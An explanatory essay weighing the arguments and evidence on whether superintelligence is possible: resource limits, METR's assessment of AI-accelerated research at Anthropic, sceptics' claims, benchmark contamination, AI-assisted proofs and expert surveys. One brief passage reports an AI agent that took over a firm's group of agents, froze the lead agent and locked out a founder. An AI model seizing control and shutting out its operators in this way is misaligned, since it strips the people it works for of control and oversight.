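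In his account of how this happened, a small group of thinkers spent years working out what would happen if superintelligence existed. When ChatGPT appeared, many of them began to assume that superintelligence would exist, without adding the missing argument for it.

This may well describe some people's thinking. But how people came to a belief doesn't settle whether it is true, and some believers offer mechanisms, including the growth models above. Newport is right that Good's argument does not explain how to build the first machine, so how well current AI can do research is important evidence. His essay is dated on this point. He wrote that the best coding models struggled to produce much beyond basic demonstrations. By 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, was saying that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code its engineers merged, according to the Korea Times. Writing code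 is still a long way from inventing a better kind of AI.

In September 2026, Newport restated his position in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*. He says nobody knows whether superintelligent machines are possible, and that if they are, people are "many, many key technical innovations" away from building them. He also says larger language models alone will not be enough. Much of this concerns present methods, the last of the four senses of "possible". In November, *IEEE Spectrum* published his article on the debate, and Welborn (2026) brought it to a wider audience in *Why a Computer Scientist Thinks Superintelligence Won’t Happen*.

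The same safety researcher cites the brain as an existence proof, and adds that its algorithms, run on fast chips in large numbers, would amount to superintelligence even without self-improvement. Another reader answers that discovering those algorithms might be incredibly difficult. Mind reading should also be possible in principle, since thoughts are physical, but nobody seems close to it. Both could be right, since computers might be capable of running algorithms that people never manage to discover.

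### Energy, chips and data

Every version of the argument depends on resources. Genewein and colleagues multiply three trends to estimate that effective computing power grows tenfold a year. Each year, computing per dollar has grown by a factor of about 1.5, investment in hardware by about 2.5, and the efficiency of algorithms by about 3. The product is 11.25, which they round down. The table shows how much yearly growth would remain if some of the trends stopped.

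| Trends that continue | Growth per year | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 11.25 times | About 180,000 times |
| Hardware and algorithms | 4.5 times | About 1,800 times |
| Algorithms only | 3 times | 243 times |

Investment can't keep growing at its current pace for long. The Korea Times puts this year's expected capital spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft at roughly $760 billion. If that spending grew to 2.5 times its size each year, it would reach almost $30 trillion in four years, about as much as the US economy produces annually.

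Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist known for making neural networks run on less memory, argued in his December 2025 post "Why AGI Will Not Happen" that hardware is near its limit too. Because computation is physical, he says, chips have to move data as well as calculate, and moving it takes more time and energy as memory grows. He thinks that graphics processors, the chips used for most AI, stopped improving much for their price around 2018, and that later gains came largely from tricks that soon run out, such as storing numbers less precisely. Going from 16 bits per number to 8 and then to 4 leaves only two more halvings before a single bit.

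Dettmers also objects that superintelligence enthusiasts treat intelligence as something that can improve itself without resources. This is a good objection to an intelligence explosion on a fixed set of computers if better algorithms depend on ever larger experiments, in which case the bottom row of the table could slow down too. But it doesn't follow that human-level intelligence needs more computing than anyone can supply. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so an imitation that used a million times as much power would still need only 20 megawatts. A better design might achieve this even if today's chips can't.

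The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder makes a milder objection in Nautilus, in reply to Leopold Aschenbrenner. Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that larger computing clusters and better algorithms would make AI better than people at nearly every task by 2027. Hossenfelder doubts that the energy and data for such rapid growth will arrive in time. Aschenbrenner projected a 10-gigawatt cluster by about 2028 and a 100-gigawatt one by about 2030. The larger one would need the output of a hundred typical power plants. Hossenfelder still agrees that AI will outsmart people before long, so her objection is about timing.

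Genewein and colleagues think developers may get around a shortage of good human text by letting AI systems learn from their own actions, in simulations or in the real world. AlphaGo Zero learned Go this way. Learning this way is harder where nobody can quickly tell a good result from a bad one, as in much of research. For example, a new training method may look excellent in a small test but fail in a large one that costs millions of dollars.

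### Measurements at Anthropic

Until recently, people could argue about AI self-improvement only by analogy. Now AI companies use AI in their own research, and some have tried to measure the effect. The most detailed evaluation by outsiders is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team spent 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data, including results for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

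The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main calculation, reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, used Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on the index had risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

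Many of the figures in circulation come from Anthropic, and even METR's rely on the company's data.

| Figure | Who produced it |
|---|---|
| Claude writes more than 80% of merged code | Anthropic, about itself |
| AI speeds up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2" (August 2026) | Anthropic, about itself |
| Progress is 1.7 times as fast | Anthropic, in the technical document for its Haiku 5.5 model |
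| Staff are about 12 times as productive with the best internal model | Anthropic's employees, in informal polls |
| Progress is 1.9 times as fast | METR, from Anthropic's data and index |
| AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration | METR, as a tentative estimate |

The August figure was less clear-cut than it sounded. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version of the same document put the central estimate just below two and called a higher true figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in it.

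The claim of twelvefold productivity deserves the least weight. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because employees answered with little effort and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size and how it framed its questions. Even if the answers were accurate, a bottleneck could explain why the overall pace was slower. If half the work went 12 times as fast and the other half did not speed up, the whole would go about 1.85 times as fast.

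METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. This matters because a company could improve its models faster just by buying chips faster, without any feedback from AI. METR's estimate of AI's share of the acceleration is much less certain. If that estimate of 80% is right, AI accounts for 0.72 of the increase from 1 to 1.9, and progress would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before without the added help from AI.

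The result also depends on how METR analysed the benchmarks. Lorica reports estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. METR warned that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that growth in the earlier period may have been unusually slow.

Judgments about whether AI progress is speeding up also depend on whether they count unreleased models. According to Noahpinion, the writer Ramez Naam argued in September that there was no sign of faster progress. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the commentator thezvi grants that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once and otherwise kept its old growth rate, but says that internal models no longer support that argument. Outsiders can't fully check this. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most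 of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

People still direct the work. McCandlish summarizes METR as concluding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. METR found that researchers mainly use AI as an assistant, though it saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. It saw no evidence of major bottlenecks in algorithms, computing or data over the next 12 months, but it was not confident about this and had changed its mind several times. In a companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026),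 METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold in July.

A doubled pace could be the start of an intelligence explosion or the result of a single large improvement in tools. Burtsev argues that fast progress is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence that AI is amplifying itself. To tell the difference, researchers would have to measure, over several generations of AI, how much each improvement adds to the next round of research and how much harder that research has become. METR's comparison covers one year at one company. If the pace settles at twice the old rate, AI will have given research a large but limited boost. If it doubles again because better models keep making research more productive, the case for an explosion will be much stronger.

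## What present systems show about the claimed limits

Many sceptics argue only that the methods behind today's leading AI systems cannot reach human-level intelligence. Their arguments imply predictions about what these systems will fail to do, and results from 2026 tested several of those predictions.

Most of the arguments concern large language models. Developers train these models to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous amount of text. They then train them further on tasks where they can score the answers. Critics say this process leaves four gaps.

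| Claimed gap | Who presses it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| No model of the physical world | Yann LeCun | A system that learns a new physical task about as quickly as a person |
| Unreliable generalisation | Gary Marcus | Dependable results on problems unlike those in training |
| Form without meaning | Emily Bender | Sound answers about situations that no text describes |
| No learning after training | Oriol Vinyals, among others | A system that improves at a job over months and keeps what it has learned |

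### LeCun on the physical world

In *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, Dina (2026) reports LeCun's view that language models are useful and handle sequences of symbols well but will not lead to real intelligence. LeCun left Meta to found AMI, which builds "world models" meant to learn, much as a child or an animal does, how the physical world behaves.

CafeF's *Lấy ví dụ về một đứa trẻ 4 tuổi* (2026) gives LeCun's arithmetic. A large model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens of about three bytes each, or roughly 100 terabytes, which a person would need hundreds of thousands of years to read. A child is awake for about 16,000 hours in its first four years, and its optic nerves carry about two megabytes a second. That is also roughly 100 terabytes, so a four-year-old has seen as much raw data as the largest models have read. LeCun concludes that more text will never be enough.

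The calculation counts bytes, which are a poor measure of what a child learns. One second of vision is nearly identical to the next, so most of the data is repetition. Children born blind receive no visual data and still learn to talk, reason and expect a dropped cup to fall. They have touch and movement, which fits LeCun's broader point that minds learn from contact with the world. But developers can train models on video or in simulations, so a limit on learning from text need not apply to those models.

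LeCun repeated his challenge on 22 November 2026, after Elon Musk hailed a new mathematical proof as the arrival of superintelligence. According to NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026), he replied that there is still no level-5 self-driving car, one that can drive anywhere a person could. Most 17-year-olds, by contrast, learn to drive in 20 hours of practice. He added that no robot comes close to what an eight-year-old can do without prior training.

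Other users replied that a 17-year-old has had 17 years of training and that self-driving cars already carry paying customers. Neither reply refutes LeCun's claim about physical skills. The cars are progress but don't meet his standard, and he thinks machines lack the general experience that a teenager has gained in 17 years.

Most definitions limit superintelligence to cognitive tasks, so a system that could not fold a shirt might still qualify. For his objection to apply to superintelligence, LeCun also has to show that cognitive work depends on physical understanding, and the evidence now suggests that mathematics, at least, does not.

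### Marcus on generalisation

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, argues that neural networks do well on problems similar to their training examples and fail unpredictably on others. He thinks reliable reasoning requires combining them with symbolic programs, which follow explicit rules. The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* (2025) cites an essay in which he argued that recent models' reliance on tools such as code interpreters had vindicated him.

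One way to test generalisation is to invent tasks that are new to every model. The ARC Prize Foundation did this with ARC-AGI-3, a set of small computer games without instructions. Players must work out the rules and goal by trial and error. People can solve every game. When the foundation released the test in March 2026, the best AI model scored about 0.5%, and by late July the best score was 30%.

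*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports two scores for OpenAI's new model, 62.7% and 99.9%. They differ because of the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and returns its moves. The lower score came from the foundation's standard harness, which favours no company, so the foundation uses that score to compare models. The higher score came from a harness with features that OpenAI had designed to manage the model's context, the limited amount of text it can work with at once. When the record of a long game exceeds that limit, the software has to shorten it or drop part of it. How well the software manages the record can determine whether the model wins.

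The lower score is fairer for ranking models, but the higher one is better evidence of what an AI system can do, because no definition of superintelligence excludes software that helps the model. Features of that software that suit this test may help less elsewhere. Either score refutes the claim that language models cannot work out unfamiliar rules. However, the foundation does not claim that Astra is AGI, and it is easier to learn in a small game with a definite win than in most workplaces.

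### Bender on form and meaning

In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on the form of language (which words occur with which) cannot learn what the words mean. They imagined a clever octopus that taps an undersea cable between two stranded islanders, learns the patterns in their messages, and starts to answer in place of one of them. Its small talk is convincing, but when the other islander faces an angry bear and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus cannot help because it has never encountered a bear or a stick.

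Searle's Chinese room never gives a wrong answer, but the octopus does, so the octopus argument makes a prediction about performance. Today's chatbots count against that prediction because they give reasonable answers to many improvised practical questions. Bender's defenders can reply that the models were trained on a great deal of text about bears and sticks, and that developers now also train models on images and the results of running code, not on form alone. The second reply protects the original argument but makes it irrelevant to current systems. Whether those systems understand anything in Bender's sense is a separate question from how well they perform.

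### Learning after training

Once training ends, a model's internal numbers normally stay fixed. An employee corrected on Monday should still remember the correction in March, but a model begins each new conversation in the same state unless the software around it supplies notes. This is why Vinyals found that today's models could not learn from experience.

ARC-AGI-3 shows that a model can learn a game's rules while playing and use them within the same session, but it does not test whether the model builds up skill over months. Notes are good for storing facts and decisions, but people don't learn skills such as playing the violin by rereading notes. Developers can also train a new version on what earlier copies did, which is slower than human learning but could spread each lesson to every copy. None of the 2026 results described here shows a single system steadily getting better at a job,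 so this objection remains unanswered.

### What benchmark scores can hide

Sceptics also doubt the tests. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming problems from real software projects, and top systems scored near 80%. OpenAI stopped reporting results on it in February 2026. Landgrebe and Smith report that OpenAI examined 138 problems that a strong model had often failed and found serious flaws in 82 of them. Some of the tests rejected code that worked. Landgrebe and Smith use such audits to argue that rising scores are not evidence of general intelligence.

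The audit also found contamination, meaning that test material had got into the training data. Models from several developers could reproduce some of the reference solutions from memory. Broken tests lower scores by rejecting correct work, while memorised answers raise them without skill. If correct solutions failed on all 82 flawed problems, a programmer who had not memorised the answers could score at most about 84%.

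A newer test, SWE-bench Pro, includes private code that models are unlikely to have seen. Leading models scored about 23% when it came out, while comparable models scored over 70% on SWE-bench Verified. The new problems are also longer and harder, as Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge, so nobody can tell how much of the drop is due to contamination.

Test scores can also mislead. In one study, researchers hid a wrong option in a multiple-choice question and asked the model to fill it in. Some commercial models could do so, which is hard to explain unless the test was in their training data. On Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, some companies privately tried many versions of a model and published only the best result. If a company tests 20 equally good versions and each score has a typical random error of 10 points, the highest score will be about 19 points too high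 on average.

Even carefully guarded tests have needed correction. FrontierMath is a set of difficult mathematics problems from Epoch AI. The best score on its hardest level, Tier 4, was about 5% in July 2025. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026 on a corrected set of 43 problems. By then Epoch had addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. The Decoder reports that OpenAI had funded the benchmark, and that this funding became public only after the company announced a record score on it.

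### The proofs of autumn 2026

Unsolved problems make a better test because their answers can't have leaked. The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of such problems, which researchers now use as an informal challenge for AI. In May 2026 an OpenAI model resolved his unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among a set of points can be exactly one unit apart. De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, say the model disproved the conjecture, which had been open for 80 years.

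Bigger claims followed, several of them about the Millennium Prize Problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose these seven problems in 2000 and offered $1 million for each solution. Before 2026, mathematicians had solved only one. The table shows how far the claims had been checked, according to reports through early December.

| Claim | Announced | How far others have checked it |
|---|---|---|
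| The Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down (OpenAI) | 8 September | Mathematicians believe the proof is correct; its computer-checked version differs from the paper |
| 722 manuscripts on many problems (OpenAI) | 6 October | Computer checks for some but not all |
| The Kakeya conjecture holds in every dimension, and the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false (OpenAI) | 26 October | OpenAI released the output for experts to study |
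| Yang–Mills theory, used in particle physics, is mathematically sound (OpenAI) | 26 October | OpenAI withheld the 1,147-page proof while five physicists examined it |
| Navier–Stokes can break down with no outside force (Alpöge and Buckmaster) | 20 November | In late November the authors had yet to release a numerical certificate that the proof needs |
| The Riemann hypothesis is true (Alpöge with Claude) | 20 November | Several independent programs accept the whole proof; no full human review |

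OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper is 166 dense pages long, and mathematicians told NPR that they had learned very little from it (*AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, 2026). OpenAI also supplied a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the Lean version does not match the paper. Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

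For the October release, OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 open problems. Boursorama's *Un modèle mystérieux d'OpenAI réalise des avancées en mathématiques* says the 722 manuscripts form 372 groups of related results, fewer than one group for every ten problems. OpenAI warned that some of the results without Lean versions might be flawed.

### How people checked the Riemann proof

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is that every zero of the zeta function (a point where the function equals zero) has a real part of exactly 1/2, apart from some well-understood cases. If this is true, the prime numbers are spread out about as evenly as they could be. One of OpenAI's October manuscripts claimed that no zero has a real part above 7/8, which was already a striking advance.

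Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released his proof as 17 million lines of Lean. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small program called the kernel checks whether each step follows from basic axioms. Claude works by statistical patterns and can make mistakes, but the kernel follows fixed rules and rejects any step that does not follow, however persuasive the argument is.

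A proof can still pass such a check and be worthless. The code might prove an easier statement, assume what it should prove or exploit a bug in the checker. Volunteers ruled out all three within a day, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Mathlib, a large shared library of mathematics in Lean, already contained an expert-vetted statement of the hypothesis, and two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement. Several checkers written in different programming languages accepted the proof, and two of them come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an invalid proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT confirmed that the main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026).

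Human understanding of the Riemann hypothesis proof has lagged behind. On 25 November a team at Anthropic published a version of about 76,000 lines. Claude wrote all of it, and ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* reports that no mathematician had read it through. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has explained the core argument in 15 steps, but Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) says that his 265-page account still lacks readable proofs of several intermediate results. Others have relied heavily on AI to produce two accounts of more than 1,000 pages each. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* found that neither had received a complete independent review, and that nobody had documented a fundamental error in the proof.

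Experts think the proof has held up, Singal (2026) reports in *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman Who “Debunked” The Claude-Alpöge Riemann*, although a claim of a fatal flaw spread online. James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician and Fields Medal winner, was 98 or 99% confident in the proof, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*. The Clay Institute still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians before it considers a prize.

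### What a new proof rules out

A formally checked proof of an open problem answers the contamination objection far better than any benchmark score, because a model can recite a stored answer to a test question but cannot have memorised a proof that nobody had found. The kernel that checks the proof is also not affected by style, length or confidence, all of which can sway a human or AI judge.

A Lean check of a proof does not show that every idea in it was new, or that the machine came up with them all. After OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement, an academic working on the same problem suggested that its model might have drawn on his unpublished work. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that OpenAI denies this. The mathematician Alessandro Masullo also has a long draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis, written without AI. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge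 Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, thezvi describes it as a distinct approach that is far from ready.

Alpöge says that he chose the approach and guided the work to the right setting, after which Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". He credits Claude with choosing the length of a long chain of mathematical transformations, a key choice in the argument. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, concludes that current AI could not have produced the proof alone. He may be right about this proof, but the objection is weaker against the October manuscripts, for which people chose the problems and a model produced the proofs.

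De Toffoli and Duede go further and argue that these are not proofs at all, because a proof must give people insight. Their definition doesn't affect whether the theorem is true. But explaining a result is also a cognitive task, so a machine that finds proofs but can't explain them well still falls short of superintelligence.

### Why mathematics is a special case

Suppose a model finds a correct proof in only one attempt in 1,000. If it makes 5,000 attempts, there is a 99.3% chance that at least one is correct, and a perfect checker will identify it. Without the checker, someone would have to find about five correct proofs among 5,000 attempts that may all look convincing. A reliable check can therefore make the whole system reliable even when the model usually fails, but most fields have no comparable check.

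For the Riemann proof, Alpöge and Claude relied on Lean and on Mathlib, which contains over two million lines of formal mathematics that people wrote over many years. In his main reply to the proof, Marcus doubts that these resources would help much in biology, business or robotics. He compares the result to Deep Blue's victory at chess, which did not generalise to much else.

The comparison with Deep Blue is weak, because Deep Blue could only play chess, while Claude also writes software and answers questions about medicine. AI systems' mathematical ability also does not depend entirely on Lean. In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model solved five of the six International Mathematical Olympiad problems in ordinary language, without any tools. OpenAI called it a general reasoning model and said that the same training system had helped produce its ChatGPT Agent. However, Olympiad problems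 have answers that experts can mark right or wrong.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good "at anything you can definitely test", including AI research. Marcus would presumably accept much of the claim about testable tasks, so they disagree partly about how much of the world people can easily test. A drug trial is a definite test but takes years, and the SWE-bench audit shows that the quick tests used for software are often wrong.

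*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) examined work that has no reliable automatic check. The team gave AI agents the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, which is the part a computer can test most easily, but the papers' original authors judged the research as a whole and rejected both results. The study covers only two cases, and more capable models have appeared since July.

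Writing shows a similar gap. In late November thezvi called AI systems "remarkably bad" at it. He quoted the journalist Kelsey Piper, who had struggled to get good detective fiction from them. Another user called Google's Gemini Neon great at writing. No program can settle that disagreement, and without an automatic test of quality it is also harder to train a model to write well.

Some failures are more basic. thezvi quotes a company founder who said an AI agent took over the firm's group of agents, froze the lead agent and locked out another founder. This began when a founder's question set off a content filter. Claude also misjudged what Claude could do. Asked for the chance of a Riemann proof within 40 days, it answered 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated".

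### Which predictions have failed

Forecasts about mathematics have been the least accurate. In June 2025 Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, said that Olympiad problems were too hard for AI under contest conditions. OpenAI announced its Olympiad result the next month. About five weeks before the Riemann proof, Tao said that the problem needed something beyond current AI and suggested 2050. Forecasters on Metaculus had expected a proof around 2035. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that expert forecasters had given a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026.

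These people were mostly wrong about timing, and few had claimed that machines could never do it. The stronger sceptical claim, that language models can only repeat or slightly rearrange what they have read, has also failed, because it cannot explain the Riemann proof or the scores on ARC-AGI-3.

LeCun's claim about physical skills still stands, and so does the objection that models do not keep learning on the job. Marcus predicted in 2024 that methods with built-in verification would help mathematics more than other fields, and so far they have. His prediction is much narrower than the claim that language models cannot generalise.

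Success on checkable problems may spread to other fields if practice on them teaches generally useful skills, such as planning a long argument or noticing a mistake. AI could also make more fields checkable, for example by building accurate simulations. Success may not spread if good judgement in law, management or research depends on feedback that is slow, disputed or missing. Repeating the July study with newer models and more papers would be a useful test, because the original authors would still have to decide whether the research was good.

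## What surveys of experts have found

Surveys give a rough idea of how many AI experts think human-level AI or superintelligence will never exist. The most direct evidence is the share who answer "never", but most surveys ask only for dates or probabilities.

When surveys have offered the option, only a few per cent of experts have said that human-level AI will never exist. In one small poll from 2016, a quarter said that superintelligence will never exist. Far more experts doubt that present methods will be enough.

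### Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed participants in a conference on the philosophy of AI, participants in conferences on AGI, members of the Greek AI association, and the 100 most-cited AI researchers. Of the 549 people they contacted, 170 replied, including only 29 of the most-cited researchers.

Müller and Bostrom asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which they defined as a machine that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". This is close to AGI. Later surveys used the same name for a standard that is much harder to reach. Respondents assumed that science would continue without major disruption and gave the years by which the chance of HLMI would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075.

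For each probability, they could also tick "never".

| Statement | Respondents who ticked "never" |
|---|---|
| The chance of HLMI will reach 10% | 2 (1.2%) |
| The chance of HLMI will reach 50% | 7 (4.1%) |
| The chance of HLMI will reach 90% | 28 (16.5%) |

Someone who ticked "never" only for a 90% probability could still think that HLMI would probably exist one day. Only the two people who ticked it for a 10% probability came close to calling HLMI impossible.

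Respondents also estimated how likely machines would be to greatly surpass every human in most professions once high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) existed. The median estimate was 10% for within two years and 75% for within 30 years. The most-cited researchers gave lower medians of 5% and 50%.

### Etzioni's poll of AAAI Fellows

Oren Etzioni, who then led the Allen Institute for AI, thought these groups did not represent the field's leading experts. In 2016 he polled the Fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a title for distinguished researchers. He gave them Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and asked when "we will achieve" it. Eighty of the 193 Fellows replied.

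| Answer | Share | Number of Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10 to 25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni added the last two rows and wrote that for 92.5% of respondents, superintelligence was beyond the foreseeable horizon. He presented this as evidence that experts do not see it as a threat. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long warned about advanced AI, published a reply objecting that people can expect superintelligence in more than 25 years and still worry about it. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years." Bostrom had also written that the experts in his own survey put too little probability on late dates.

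Three-quarters of the Fellows thought that people would achieve superintelligence at some point, counting every row except "never". The quarter who said "never" are still a substantial minority. They were highly accomplished researchers, and the question was about superintelligence itself.

However, the poll had no questions about reasons or probabilities. A Fellow who answered "never" might have thought that no machine could be that intelligent, that nobody would find out how to build one, or that governments would forbid it. A Fellow who thought the chance was 40% might also have chosen "never" as the closest answer. And the answers of 20 people in 2016, six years before ChatGPT, are weak evidence of what experts believe now.

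### AI Impacts' surveys of published researchers

AI Impacts has run much larger surveys since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes the 2023 round, in which 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues answered at least some of the questions.

Under the survey's definition, HLMI exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents were asked to ignore tasks for which being human is intrinsically an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to consider whether the machines could be built, not whether anyone would use them. The definition covers physical work, so in that respect it is broader than most definitions of superintelligence. But it only requires machines to be better than workers, not far better.

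The combined answers of the 1,714 people who responded to the question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. A year earlier, the 50% date was 2060.

AI Impacts published its next survey in September 2026, using answers from December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the team sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses, received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake. The date for a 50% chance had moved to 2042.

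Readers cannot tell from these dates how many respondents think HLMI is impossible. In 2023 each person gave three pairs of years and probabilities, such as 10% by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2090. The team fitted a smooth curve, called a gamma distribution, to each person's answers and then averaged the curves. Every such curve approaches 100% as the years go on, so someone who is certain that HLMI will never exist can only show up in the average as someone who expects it extremely late.

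The way the team combines answers also affects the date. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both fitting the curves and combining them require judgement. Suppose three researchers put the chance of HLMI by 2040 at 90%, 20% and 10%. The mean is 40% and the median is 20%, and both are reasonable summaries.

### How the wording moved the answer by 69 years

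Grace and colleagues also asked 774 respondents about the "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents have consistently put this decades later than HLMI. But a job is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job, and full automation should become possible no later than HLMI.

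| Survey | 50% chance for all tasks (HLMI) | 50% chance for all occupations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Grace and colleagues don't know why the gap is so large, but they point to two differences in how they asked the questions. They told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption only in the HLMI question. And before giving a date for all occupations, respondents had to consider four jobs, including surgeon, and then name one they thought would be among the last to become automatable. After thinking about the hardest cases, people may give a later date for all occupations.

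Another experiment in the 2023 survey changed only the form of the question. Half of the respondents gave the year by which they thought HLMI had a fixed probability of existing, such as 50%. The others gave the probability that it would exist within a fixed time, such as 20 years. The first group's answers implied a 50% chance within 17 years, while the second group's implied a 50% chance within 34 years. The 2047 date comes from combining both groups' answers.

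The team also estimated timelines indirectly, by asking people what share of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they began working in it. An area that had covered 40% of the distance in ten years, for example, would cover the remaining 60% in another 15 years at the same pace. The median projection was 19 years. The survey's estimates for human-level performance were therefore 19, 24 or 93 years, depending on whether the question concerned progress in one area, all tasks or all occupations.

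These differences are so large that no single date from the surveys deserves much confidence. Changes in the answers to the same question are more informative, because the wording is the same in each round and so can't explain the change. Experts' expected dates for both tasks and occupations became much earlier from 2022 to 2023, and earlier again in the 2024 answers.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

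The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers collected between 20 April and 11 May 2026 from a panel that the institute questions regularly. The panel includes AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers, as well as superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions on many subjects. The participants included 264 experts and superforecasters who had also completed the first round in 2025.

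The institute's standard for AGI is higher than the one used here. In every mainly non-physical occupation, a commercially available system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks. Running it must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. Such a system would be considerably better than a typical worker but might be worse than the best. A footnote to the institute's post describes the standard as exceeding "top human performance", which would be even harder to meet.

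Panellists estimated the probability that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and when this would happen if it did. The median expert gave a probability of 80% and a median year of 2050. Superforecasters also gave a probability of 80%, with a median year of 2047.

The experts gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100. If it does, they gave it a 50% chance of arriving by 2050, so the overall chance by 2050 is about 40% (0.8 × 0.5), not 50%. On the same condition, they gave a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, or about 20% and 60% overall.

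Even these figures are approximate, because the product of two medians may differ from the median overall forecast. The table illustrates this with three imaginary experts whose medians match the panel's.

| Expert | Chance of AGI before 2100 | Chance by 2050, if it comes before 2100 | Overall chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90% | 90% | 81% |
| Second | 80% | 30% | 24% |
| Third | 40% | 50% | 20% |
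| Median | 80% | 50% | 24% |

Multiplying the medians gives 40%, but the median overall forecast is 24%. Only the institute's individual answers could show how close the real panel is to 40%.

The remaining 20% also covers the possibilities that AGI arrives after 2100, that a war or a ban prevents it, and that it exists but most panellists don't agree that it does. The median expert therefore probably sees a much lower than 20% chance that AGI is impossible.

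### Whether present methods are enough

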